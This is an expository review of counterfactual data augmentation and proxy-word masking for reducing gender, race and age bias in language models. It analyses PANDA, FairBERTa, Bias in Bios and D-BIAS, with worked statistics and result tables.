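The "they" sentences have the same mix of occupations as the original corpus. Between "she" and "he", however, the odds ratio is still 1/36.

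For an axis with *k* attributes, if *N*(*c*) is the total number of sentences with context *c*, the expected count after replacement is

*n′*(*a*, *c*) = (*N*(*c*) − *n*(*a*, *c*)) / (*k* − 1).

The more often a group appeared in some context before, the less often it appears there afterwards. A group that had more than an equal share ends up with less than one, and this overshoot is 1/(*k* − 1) of the original surplus, where *k* is the number of values on the demographic axis. The overshoot is largest when *k* is small. In PANDA, it is half the surplus for gender, which has three values, a quarter for age, which has five, and a fifth for race, which has six. Drawing the new value from all *k*, including the current one, would remove the overshoot. For gender, that would mean leaving a third of the one-person passages unchanged.

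However, most training passages probably mention more than one person. Qian and colleagues cut their corpus into passages of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Algorithm 1 changes one person in each. They leave changing several people at once to future work. If a passage mentions two people equally often, the algorithm changes each of them only half the time, and with more people it changes each even less often.

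| People per passage | Odds ratio between "she" and "he" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 9.3 |

These figures assume that every person is equally likely to be chosen and that each occupation belongs to one person. But the draw is over words, so someone with many pronouns is more likely to be chosen than someone mentioned once. If the draw picks a race or age term, nobody's gender changes.

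So the procedure overcorrects in passages about one person and corrects too little in passages about several. In a mixed corpus the two errors partly cancel. Qian and colleagues expect their method to weaken associations, and it may well do so, but the sampling step doesn't guarantee independence the way copying or replacing half the text does.

### Other reasons for the rule

Even in a single sentence, a proxy word is a bad way to signal a group, because readers need the stereotype to understand it. Replacement lists can introduce such words by accident. The list of words for old age in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* includes "curmudgeon", which means a bad-tempered person and only suggests an old one. The language model in that example uses "senior" instead, but a cruder program might change a sentence about a young researcher into one about a curmudgeon. The sample code from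 Pérez-Peralta and colleagues pairs "priest" with "nun", which changes the person's role in the church as well as their gender.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly criticise the pair "manager" and "manageress" in the list by Lu and colleagues. "Manager" has become a neutral word, and treating it as male preserves the older meaning. "He is a manager" produces the copy "She is a manageress", so "manager" gains no new sentences about women. If "manager" appeared 90 times with "he" and 20 times with "she" in the original text, adding the copies leaves those counts unchanged.

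A word can be a demographic term for one person and a proxy for another. "Husband" means a man, but it also suggests that his spouse is a woman. Qian and colleagues worried that crowdworkers asked to change the woman's gender in "she saw her husband" would write "he saw his wife". The rule requires "he saw his husband", which breaks that association. Experts who checked 300 of the rewritten snippets found no mistakes of this kind.

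Changing words beyond the demographic ones can also alter what a text says. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) compares two methods of turning a biography of Amy, who has a Bachelor of Science and a Bachelor of Nursing, into one of a man named Frank. A dictionary that pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" gave Frank a "Spinster of Science". A neural rewriter kept the science degree but changed the nursing degree to a Master of Nursing. The second error is arguably worse, because it is harder to spot in a fluent sentence and gives the man a higher qualification than the woman had.

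Errors like these matter most when the text comes with a correct answer, or label. Both Lu and colleagues and Qian and colleagues give the rewritten text the label of the original. Suppose the task is to name a person's occupation from a biography, and the label is "surgeon". The label is still correct after "he" is changed to "she", but if "surgeon" is changed to "nurse", the model learns from a wrong answer. The same edit can also make the label wrong when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A doctor washed her hands" follows from "The surgeon washed her hands", but not from "The nurse washed her hands".

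In languages such as Spanish, the rule of leaving proxy words unchanged has to apply to the occupation rather than its spelling, because the word for an occupation can change with gender. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019) explains that replacing the Spanish article "el" with "la" isn't enough to turn a male engineer into a female one. The noun "ingeniero" must change its ending too, as must an adjective such as "experto".

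### What the proof does not cover

The proof covers only the association between an attribute and its context, so words within the context can remain associated with each other. Suppose 40 of the 90 sentences about nurses mention pink, and 10 of the 110 about surgeons do. The odds ratio between "nurse" and "pink" is (40 × 100) / (50 × 10), or 8. Adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped doubles all four counts, so the odds ratio is still 8.

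An association between two words can be a remnant of gender bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues call this indirect bias and suggest "football" and "business" as a possible example, since both tend to appear with words for men. They add that not all such associations should be removed. Engineers and cars are both associated with men, but the association between them may have little to do with gender. Swapping pronouns can't separate the associations that come from gender bias from those that don't, and a model may still infer gender from the words left unchanged.

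The proof also assumes that the swap catches every demographic term. If a word list included "mom" but not the British spelling "mum", the swap would turn "She is a nurse and a mum" into "He is a nurse and a mum". Because "mum" stays unchanged as part of the context, the new text weakens its link with "she", which is part of its meaning, but preserves its link with "nurse", which is a stereotype. Some words have no counterpart. Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention "breastfeed" and "uterus", and acknowledge that strict pairs of male and female words leave out non-binary people.

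Finally, making two words independent in the corpus doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them as independent. Nadkarni and colleagues tested a similar assumption with facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They found the stage of training at which a model learned each fact, then repeated that stage without the documents that mentioned both terms (here, "Paris" and "France"). The model learned less but still did 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It may have relied on documents from earlier stages, or on chains of documents that linked the two terms. A link between "nurse" and "she" could survive in the same ways, particularly if the model was trained on ordinary text before the balanced corpus.

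## How well has swapping only the demographic words worked?

A balanced corpus is only useful if a model trained on it is less biased. Lu and colleagues tested this in 2018 by swapping gendered words, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen", and leaving words such as "doctor" and "nurse" unchanged. Their list contained 124 pairs, according to Hall Maudslay and colleagues.

### Pronouns and occupations in 2018

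Lu and colleagues worked with a language model and two coreference models, which decide whether two expressions in a text refer to the same person. To measure bias in a coreference model, they put occupations into sentence templates, as in "The doctor ran because he is late", and made a second version of each sentence with "she". The model gives a score *s* to the link between the occupation and the pronoun. The bias for an occupation *o* is the average difference over all the templates:

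bias(*o*) = average of [*s*(*o*, he) − *s*(*o*, she)].

The overall bias is the average of |bias(*o*)| over all occupations. Because of the absolute value, a lean towards men in one occupation can't cancel a lean towards women in another. For the language model, *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the occupation follows "He is a" or "She is a".

They compared swapping with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which leaves the text unchanged and removes the gender component from the vectors of neutral words such as "doctor". The table shows the overall bias.

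| Method | Coreference model by Lee and colleagues | Coreference model by Clark and Manning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 2.95 | 0.054 |
| Neutralised vectors | 2.03 | 2.50 | 0.015 |
| Swapped words | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.029 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.72 | not tested |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the bias in both coreference models, and their accuracy hardly changed. Neutralising the vectors before training removed much less. In the language model, the vectors could only be neutralised after training. That lowered the bias further than swapping did, but it ruined the model's ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose from 83 to 1,128, but only to 84 with swapping.

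Combining the methods could also overcorrect. When Lu and colleagues trained Clark and Manning's model on swapped text and then neutralised its vectors after training, the overall bias was 2.03, and almost every occupation now leaned towards women.

The language model's bias was small before swapping. Its value of 0.054 means that an occupation was typically about 5.5% more probable after one pronoun than after the other. Swapping reduced the bias by 46% when words that refer to a named person were exempt, and by 85% when no words were exempt. A larger reduction without exemptions is plausible, because exemptions leave more of the association in the corpus. But the test sentences are also made by swapping pronouns without exemptions, which favours the version without them.

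### How Qian and colleagues built PANDA

Simple word lists have trouble with pronouns, and they also can't tell whether "black" describes a person or a chess piece. Qian and colleagues therefore had people write the examples in PANDA. The team took text from Wikipedia, novels, film reviews and datasets for question answering and logical inference. They found passages likely to mention someone's gender, race or age by searching for 785 known demographic terms and using software that recognises names.

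Crowdworkers then handled each passage in three steps. One worker marked the words that carried demographic information. Another chose the attribute that each word expressed, such as "woman". A third received one marked word and a new attribute, and rewrote the passage with as few changes as possible. The work took five months. About 70% of the 98,583 rewrites change gender, and race and age account for roughly 15% each.

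The perturber, which learned from these pairs, has 406 million parameters. It takes as input a passage, a word in it and the new attribute. Qian and colleagues compared its output with human rewrites using BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording that runs from 0 to 100. The perturber scored 86.7, while the rule-based tools AugLy and TextFlint scored 80.6 and 72.3. It therefore imitates the crowdworkers better than the tools do, including any mistakes the crowdworkers made.

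### FairBERTa against RoBERTa

FairBERTa has the same design as RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps in text, but its training text went through the perturber first. Qian and colleagues compared the two models using training corpora of 16GB and 160GB. For the larger size, they used the original RoBERTa instead of training their own.

They used three kinds of test. HolisticBias puts different descriptions of people into the same sentence templates, and the score is the percentage of pairs of descriptions that the model treats significantly differently. The word-association tests, WEAT and SEAT, check whether the model's internal representations of words for one group are closer to those of certain concepts than words for another group are. The score is the percentage of tests that show a significant association. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other,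 and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs and 0 on the others.

| Test | RoBERTa, 160GB | FairBERTa, 160GB | RoBERTa, 16GB | FairBERTa, 16GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 40.6 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 19.9 |
| HolisticBias, race | 28.4 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| HolisticBias, age | 36.4 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
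| Word associations | 60.0 | 36.7 | 53.5 | 40.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.0 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 51.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 53.9 | 57.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.6 | 63.2 |

FairBERTa did better in ten of the 14 comparisons and worse in three, with one tie. The clearest gain was in the word-association tests, where the share of significant results fell from 60.0% to 36.7% with the larger corpus. Scores for gender improved most consistently, in all four comparisons. Scores for race improved slightly on HolisticBias but not on CrowS-Pairs, where the larger models' score moved further from the ideal, from 53.9 to 57.6. Scores for age improved in two comparisons and got worse in two. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder because people express it in so many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

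Some of these differences are tiny. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, 516 race pairs and 87 age pairs, so the improvement in gender from 52.3 to 51.9 comes from one pair, and the deterioration in race comes from 19. Qian and colleagues also mention earlier criticism of the quality of the CrowS-Pairs sentences. I would give the CrowS-Pairs results less weight than those of the word-association tests. However, each column describes only one pretrained model, so chance in training could have affected any of the scores.

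Training on the perturbed text did not generally harm the model's abilities. Averaged over six language tasks, FairBERTa scored 83.32 to RoBERTa's 83.26 with the smaller corpus, and 84.65 to 84.29 with the larger one.

### Do the answers change less?

Those tests measure a model before it is fine-tuned (adapted to a task). The fairscore is the percentage of a fine-tuned classifier's answers that change when the text is perturbed. Qian and colleagues calculated it for five tasks, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on perturbed data (fairtuning).

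| Model | Average fairscore after ordinary fine-tuning | After fairtuning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16GB | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16GB | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| RoBERTa, 160GB | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160GB | 3.57 | 3.19 |

Fairtuning lowered every model's average fairscore, by 0.84 points on average, and reduced average accuracy by less than one point. Qian and colleagues also report that perturbing both the pretraining text and the task data works better than perturbing either alone. With the larger corpus, though, FairBERTa's fairscore was only 0.04 points better than RoBERTa's once both had been fairtuned, so fairtuning alone does almost as well on this measure.

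RTE, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, is an exception to the averages. Fairtuning made the RTE fairscore worse for three models and left the fourth unchanged. FairBERTa's score with the larger corpus doubled from 3.23 to 6.45, but RTE has only about 130 suitable test examples, so the increase amounts to about four answers.

A more general weakness is that the same perturber produces both the training text and the test text. A fairtuned model may have learned to ignore quirks in the perturber's rewrites as well as the change of group. Using a second rewriting system only for testing would show how much of the gain depends on sharing one perturber.

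Swapping demographic words in a text can also change the correct answer. In a made-up example from Qian and colleagues, "John saw his uncle" doesn't follow from "John saw his aunt". If "aunt" becomes "uncle", it does, because the two sentences are then identical.

To see how often this happens, Qian and colleagues asked an expert to label 125 perturbed examples, 25 from each task. The expert agreed with the original label in 116 cases. All nine disagreements came from two tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They attribute most of the disagreements to noise in the original data. That is plausible, but the expert didn't label the unperturbed versions, so the check can't separate old errors from new ones. Nine doubtful labels in 125 is 7%, more than the 3% to 5% of answers that changed in the fairscore tests. Even a few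 wrong labels could matter when the differences between models are this small.

### A cheaper replication, with a control

Few researchers can repeat an experiment that used 256 graphics processors for about three days. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a much smaller model, trained on about 100 million words in roughly 30 processor-hours. They first checked that it was a reasonable stand-in for BERT, an older model of the same general type as RoBERTa. When they applied a range of bias-reduction methods to both, the changes in bias and performance correlated at 0.98 between the two models.

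They then trained the small model from scratch on differently prepared versions of the text, and measured bias as the average of its scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped ways of completing a sentence. In one version, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. Bias stayed clearly lower than in ordinary training, and runs with four different random starting points gave similar results. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up.

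Adding copies to a corpus repeats a lot of text, which might change a model by itself. To test this, Trhlik and colleagues trained another model on a corpus that duplicated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Performance dropped just as much, but bias fell only slightly. Most of the reduction in bias must therefore come from the swapped words, while the drop in performance seems to come from the duplication.

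They also repeated the PANDA procedure for gender and race. It reduced bias more than adding gender-swapped copies did, and it slightly improved performance. One likely reason is that it covers race as well as gender. Trhlik and colleagues also suggest that the perturber adds variety and may tidy up badly written sentences. If so, part of the benefit comes from rewriting the text rather than from changing who appears in it.

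### The same swap in both directions

*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* provides the strongest evidence that gendered words alone can change what a model learns. The researchers further trained copies of BERT on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped datasets, four times each with different random seeds. Since the datasets differ only in their gendered words, any systematic difference between the resulting models must come from those words.

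| Test | No bias | Stereotyped dataset | Anti-stereotyped dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0 | 0.93 | −0.75 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 61.03 | 58.86 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.92 | 52.77 |

On WEAT, which here measures how strongly the model links men with science and women with art, the association reversed. The StereoSet score changed by only two points, and the model trained on anti-stereotyped data still preferred stereotyped answers. The researchers explain that StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs test many associations that their datasets did not change. WEAT used many of the same words as the training data, which makes it the best test of whether the swap worked but a poor measure of the model's bias in general.

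The researchers used the two models to find out where a network stores such associations. They removed the least important weights (the numbers a network learns) from each model, then looked for weights that remained in only one. These made up less than 0.5% of the total. Moving them towards or beyond their values in the other model shifted the bias in the intended direction, while changing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little effect. The edited models lost at most about one percentage point on two language tasks.

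This result also helped reduce bias in a model trained on unrelated Wikipedia text. Moving that model's weights away from those of the stereotyped model removed its bias on WEAT, but moving them towards those of the anti-stereotyped model gave mixed results.

### Fine-tuning newer models

Most developers start from a finished model, so it matters in practice whether a short period of training on swapped text can undo what the model has already learned. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, from December 2025, tests this on Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama is by far the largest model in any of these swapping experiments, though it is small by current standards.

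The word lists follow a rule similar to PANDA's, excluding professions and characteristics that only suggest a group, such as "nurse" for women. After removing strongly stereotyped sentences, the researchers prepared a corpus of 50 million tokens in two ways. The basic version swaps words from a list. In the careful version, a language model chooses most of the replacements and checks the result for grammar and factual errors. For gender, a human judge approved 40% of the basic version's decisions and 77% of the careful version's.

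The most useful control was fine-tuning each model on unchanged text as well. The versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on swapped text did better than the released model on all four standard bias tests, but the version fine-tuned on unchanged text did better still on three of them. On CrowS-Pairs, for instance, the released model scored 64.1, the unchanged-text version 60.3, and the swapped-text versions 63.1 and 62.5. Without this control, an improvement that came from fine-tuning itself would have been credited to the swap. The results for the two smaller models were also mixed.

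The researchers also built a simpler test of occupations, in which the model completes sentences such as "The nurse is a". The score measures the balance of male and female words in 1,000 completions for each group of occupations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores correspond to these shares of female words.

| Fine-tuning text | Stereotypically female occupations | Stereotypically male occupations |
|---|---|---|
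| None | 71% | 21% |
| Unchanged text | 60% | 20% |
| Basic swap | 85% | 64% |
| Careful swap | 74% | 53% |

Here the swap had a large effect that unchanged text didn't have. With the careful version, the completions for stereotypically male occupations were almost balanced. But for stereotypically female occupations, both versions produced more female words than the released model.

The cause is probably that the procedure swaps in only one direction. Men appeared more often in the corpus, so the procedure turned sentences about men into sentences about women and left the rest alone. In the earlier example of 200 sentences, doing this to half the "he" sentences would raise women's share of surgeons from 18% to 59%, but also their share of nurses from 89% to 94%. The researchers also blame swapping in one direction, together with the removal of stereotyped sentences. Swapping in both directions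 would have produced sentences about male nurses as well, without changing the word "nurse".

Gender was also much easier to swap than age or religion. People use "he" and "she" whatever the subject, but they seldom mention age or religion unless it is relevant. The human judge approved only 23% of the basic version's decisions for age and 6% for religion. The careful version was more accurate, but it changed only 2% of sentences for age and 6% for religion, so the balance of groups in the corpus barely changed. The researchers tested the effect on models only for gender.

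Swapped text can also make a model worse at ordinary language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They swapped the gendered words, had a larger model rephrase each sentence with more context, and discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning was most uncertain, as measured with the smaller model. They tested five models, the largest being Llama-3.2-1B, and report these figures for BERT and GPT-2.

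| Model and method | StereoSet bias (ideal 50) | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | Language score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unaltered | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain swap | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, swap with context | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
| GPT-2, unaltered | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain swap | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, swap with context | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

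The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. The plain swap reduced bias but lowered BERT's score by more than 11 points and GPT-2's by nearly eight. Adding context restored most of the lost points and usually reduced bias a little further. When Parihar and colleagues adapted the models to other tasks, the two methods mostly left similar amounts of bias.

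The study compared the debiased model with the original model, but not with a version fine-tuned on unchanged text. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of news commentary may therefore have caused some of the loss in language ability and some of the reduction in bias.

Swapping only the pronouns can narrow a gender gap more than elaborate rewriting does. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a classifier whose accuracy differed by 7.2 percentage points between the genders. Adding a pronoun-swapped copy of each sentence reduced the gap to 0.7 points, while adding examples written with a large language model reduced it to 1.9. Overall accuracy dipped to 95.6% with the pronoun swap.

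### The missing comparison

Qian and colleagues compared a model trained on text that had been through the perturber with one trained on text that hadn't. They didn't train a third model on text in which proxy words such as "surgeon" changed along with the demographic terms, so FairBERTa's results don't show how much leaving proxy words unchanged contributes. The results support the procedure as a whole, which also changes names, alters how often each group appears and rewrites sentences in the perturber's style.

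The later experiments don't directly compare swapping demographic words with changing proxy words in the text, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Trhlik and colleagues' duplication control shows that swapping matters, but all their swapped corpora leave proxy words alone. Parihar and colleagues use a larger model to add context, which could introduce new proxy words, but nobody controlled which ones or in which direction. Lu and colleagues came closest when they compared swapping pronouns with neutralising the vectors for proxy words such as "doctor". But neutralising happens inside the model and is designed to remove gender, which is quite different from rewriting "surgeon" as "nurse" in the text.

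A direct comparison would need at least three models with the same design and the same amount of training text. The first would be trained on the original text, the second on text with only the demographic terms swapped, and the third on text with occupations swapped as well. A fourth, trained on paraphrases that leave every person's group unchanged, would show the effect of rewriting alone. The small models of Trhlik and colleagues would make this feasible, at about 30 processor-hours each. Based on the word counts, the third model should link "nurse" with "she" almost as strongly as the first. If it lost the link as fully as the second model did, the usual explanation for leaving proxy words unchanged would be wrong, at least for models of that size.

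## Do the unchanged words still carry bias, and does masking them help?

Swapping demographic terms leaves words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged. This suits training meant to stop a model from linking surgeons with men. But when a model makes decisions about people, such as whom to invite to an interview, the unchanged words can do harm. If men and women tend to write different things about themselves, the model can treat them differently even if the text contains no "he" or "she".

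### How a gap can arise without demographic terms

Suppose a classifier guesses people's occupations from their biographies, and someone has removed every name and pronoun. Of 100 female surgeons, 40 mention yoga, and of 100 male surgeons, 10 do. Surgeons' biographies seldom mention yoga, so the classifier recognises 80% of the surgeons who leave it out and only 50% of those who mention it. (The figures are invented.) It then recognises

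- 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68% of the women
- 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 80% = 77% of the men.

The gap of nine percentage points is the product of two differences:

gap = (share of women who use the word − share of men who use it) × (recognition rate with the word − recognition rate without it) = 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09.

The gap disappears if either difference is zero. The classifier's developers can't change how surgeons write about themselves, so they have to stop the classifier from depending on the word.

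A swap test would miss this gap because the biographies contain no demographic terms. The original and swapped versions are identical, so the classifier gives both the same answer and the fairscore is a perfect 0. Training on swapped text wouldn't close the gap, because each swapped copy keeps both the word "yoga" and the label "surgeon", so yoga stays as rare among surgeons as before.

### Biographies without names and pronouns

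In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) looked for such gaps in real text. They collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations, and trained three classifiers to predict each person's occupation from everything after the first sentence, which states it. The simplest classifier used only which words occurred, another averaged the words' vectors, and the third was a neural network that processed the words in order. They trained each classifier once on the full text and once on scrubbed text, with first names, pronouns, "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms" deleted.

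Their measure, the gap in true positive rates, is the share of women in an occupation whom the classifier recognises minus the share of men. With the full text, the simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of the surgeons the classifier recognised. A recruiter using it to find surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has.

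As with surgeons, classifiers tended to do worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. The correlation between the gap between genders and the share of women was between 0.82 and 0.86. Scrubbing narrowed the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy, but some remained large, and the correlation only fell to between 0.71 and 0.74. Scrubbed text can still hint at gender, which De-Arteaga and colleagues compare to an orchestra audition where a curtain hides the players but not the sound of their shoes.

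To measure how much information about gender was left, they trained further classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations, so knowing the occupation didn't help and random guessing would be right half the time. The simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%.

For this, the neural network relied most on the words "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Most of these are demographic terms by the contradiction test, not proxy words. The scrubbing list was short, and a longer one such as PANDA's would have caught them. But the researchers also plotted every word in the vocabulary by its correlation with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated ones "would not be feasible".

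Although scrubbing removed the word "she" from the training text, the neural network that predicted occupations still gave the word a good deal of weight when it was later applied to full biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the network's pretrained word vectors, which already contained information about "she".

### Neutral words that still group by gender

Word vectors can still carry information about gender after an attempt to remove it. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which removes the gender direction from the vectors of neutral words. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 most towards women, excluding words on the lists of gendered terms. They then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity, without using gender labels. The groups matched the original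 leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

They also tested a method that confines gender to one coordinate of each vector, which users can then drop, and the match was 85.6%. In a further experiment, they trained a classifier on the original leanings of 1,000 words and used it to predict those of 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9% of the 4,000 with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and for 96.5% with the single-coordinate method.

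This happens because both methods change how close a neutral word is to "he" and "she" but hardly change how close neutral words are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer nearer to words for women, but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Swapping pronouns has a similar limit, since it left the odds ratio between "nurse" and "pink" at 8 in the earlier example. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a résumé classifier could use such links to favour men while being "oblivious" to gender.

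The percentages may overstate the problem, because some of the grouping probably comes from subject matter. The male-leaning words include "teammates" and "training camp", and the female-leaning ones include "bra" and "sew". Words about sport and words about clothing would form separate groups even in a corpus without gender bias. The lists of gendered terms also missed at least one word, "mums", which was treated as neutral. A classifier can still exploit a link between "bra" and "sew", whatever its origin.

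### Why scrubbing fails on a pretrained model

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) examines whether scrubbing works when a model has already learned from a large body of text. One task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers trained on these comments tend to flag harmless ones that mention certain groups. The word "gay", for example, appears in 0.5% of all the comments but 3% of the toxic ones.

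Steed and colleagues removed mentions of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim", from the data they used to fine-tune RoBERTa and a network of the same design that had no pretraining. In the network without pretraining, the pattern of bias across the terms after scrubbing had almost no correlation with the original pattern (0.09). In RoBERTa the correlation was 0.93, so the same groups still fared worst. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa had already learned from the web that people often use "gay" as an insult. Their classifier labelled a text as toxic when "gay" was the only word in it.

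They also tried balancing the biographies collected by De-Arteaga and colleagues by discarding some from the more common gender in each occupation, but this hardly changed the gaps. The remaining biographies were unaltered, so the female surgeons' biographies still differed from the male surgeons'. Swapping also balances the data, but it does so by making the same biography appear with both genders. The biographies in this experiment had no pronouns left to swap, so the result shows only that equal numbers of men and women are not enough when they write differently.

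Another result from Steed and colleagues is more relevant to models such as FairBERTa. They reduced the gender bias in RoBERTa before fine-tuning it, and the bias of the final classifier stayed almost the same. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose biographies had used "he" as those whose biographies had used "she". A less biased pretrained model evidently doesn't guarantee a less biased classifier, though swapping words in the training text might do better than the method they tested, which edits word vectors.

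Masking only the group words has limits with more recent models too. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) examines training data written by language models. Replacing words such as "Arabic" with a blank helped noticeably when 5% of the added text was biased, but less at higher proportions, where subtler forms of bias had more influence.

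### How D-BIAS chooses which words to mask

If the remaining words carry the bias, they can be removed too. *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) presents D-BIAS, a method that replaces demographic terms with a blank during fine-tuning, then does the same to the words that most often appear with them. PANDA, by contrast, protects those words.

D-BIAS finds proxy words by counting. For a word *w* and a demographic term *a*, let *p*(*w*) and *p*(*a*) be the shares of texts that contain each, and *p*(*w*, *a*) the share that contain both. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the two appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

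PMI(*w*; *a*) = log [*p*(*w*, *a*) / (*p*(*w*) *p*(*a*))].

Dividing PMI by −log *p*(*w*, *a*) gives normalised PMI (nPMI), which ranges from −1 for words that never appear together to 1 for words that always do, with 0 indicating independence.

For example, in an invented set of 1,000 biographies, "she" appears in 400, "husband" in 50, and both in 45. If the two words were independent, they would appear together in 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of the biographies, but they appear together in 4.5%. The PMI is log(0.045 / 0.02) = 0.81, using natural logarithms. Dividing by −log 0.045 = 3.10 gives an nPMI of 0.26. The table adds three other words.

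| Word | Biographies with the word | Of these, with "she" | PMI | nPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husband | 50 | 45 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| university | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| software | 100 | 20 | −0.69 | −0.18 |
| doula | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.15 |

The last row shows why the normalisation is useful. "Doula" has a higher PMI than "husband" based on only two biographies, but a lower nPMI.

D-BIAS calculates this score for each word with every demographic term, and masks the word throughout the training data if its highest score reaches a threshold *θ*. "Software" scores −0.18 with "she", but if the other 600 biographies use "he", it scores 0.11 with "he", so D-BIAS compares 0.11 with *θ*. Panda and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and chose the one that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of texts. D-BIAS exempts common function words such as "the".

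The method ignores meaning, so "husband" and "software" both qualify if their scores are high enough, although only "husband" has lexical gender. Nobody has to decide whether "maid" names a gender, which avoids the difficulty that Bolukbasi and colleagues had with their list. But the counts can be misleading when a demographic term is rare. If 500 of 100,000 comments contain "gay", a misspelling that occurs only once, in one of those 500, has an nPMI of 0.46, well above that of "husband" in the example. This probably explains some odd entries among the top-scoring words in the Wikipedia comments, such as "tautological" and "humus" for "jewish".

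### What proxy masking achieved

Panda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the biographies and on the Wikipedia comments. For the biographies, they took the square root of the average squared gap across all 28 occupations, which gives large gaps more weight. For the comments, they averaged the false positive rate (the share of harmless comments flagged as toxic) over the identity terms, both on test sentences built from templates and on real comments. As a control, they also trained a classifier with 30% of all words masked at random.

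| Words masked | Occupation: gap | Occupation: accuracy | Toxicity: false positives, templates | Toxicity: false positives, real comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | 86.0% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| Random words | 0.110 | 85.4% | 7.7% | 4.9% |
| Demographic terms (scrubbing) | 0.103 | 85.9% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Demographic terms and proxy words | 0.088 | 84.4% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

On the biographies, most of the improvement came from scrubbing. Masking the proxy words as well reduced the gap by a further 0.015 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. It made a large difference for some occupations, such as models, where the gap fell from about 36 points with no masking to about 12. But the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation was 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.72 with scrubbing alone.

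In the control, masking random words reduced the gap to 0.110, almost as far as scrubbing did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from hiding words of any kind, which also hides some pronouns and proxy words by chance. A gentler variant masks proxy words only some of the time, and only those tied to a demographic term in the same biography. It reduced the gap to 0.101 and was no less accurate than scrubbing, but the gap was hardly better than scrubbing's.

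Proxy masking had its clear success in toxicity classification. Masking proxy words cut the false positive rate on the templates by three quarters, while scrubbing and random masking did not lower it. The classifier flagged practically every harmless sentence containing "gay" without masking, and proxy masking reduced that rate to 38% or 18% (the text and a figure caption give different values).

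The effect is probably large because many of the words that appear most often with "gay" in the Wikipedia comments are slurs and insults. If the trainer masks "gay" but leaves the insults, a pretrained model learns that the insults indicate toxicity. It already associates them with "gay", so it may flag that word too when tested. Masking the insults as well prevents this.

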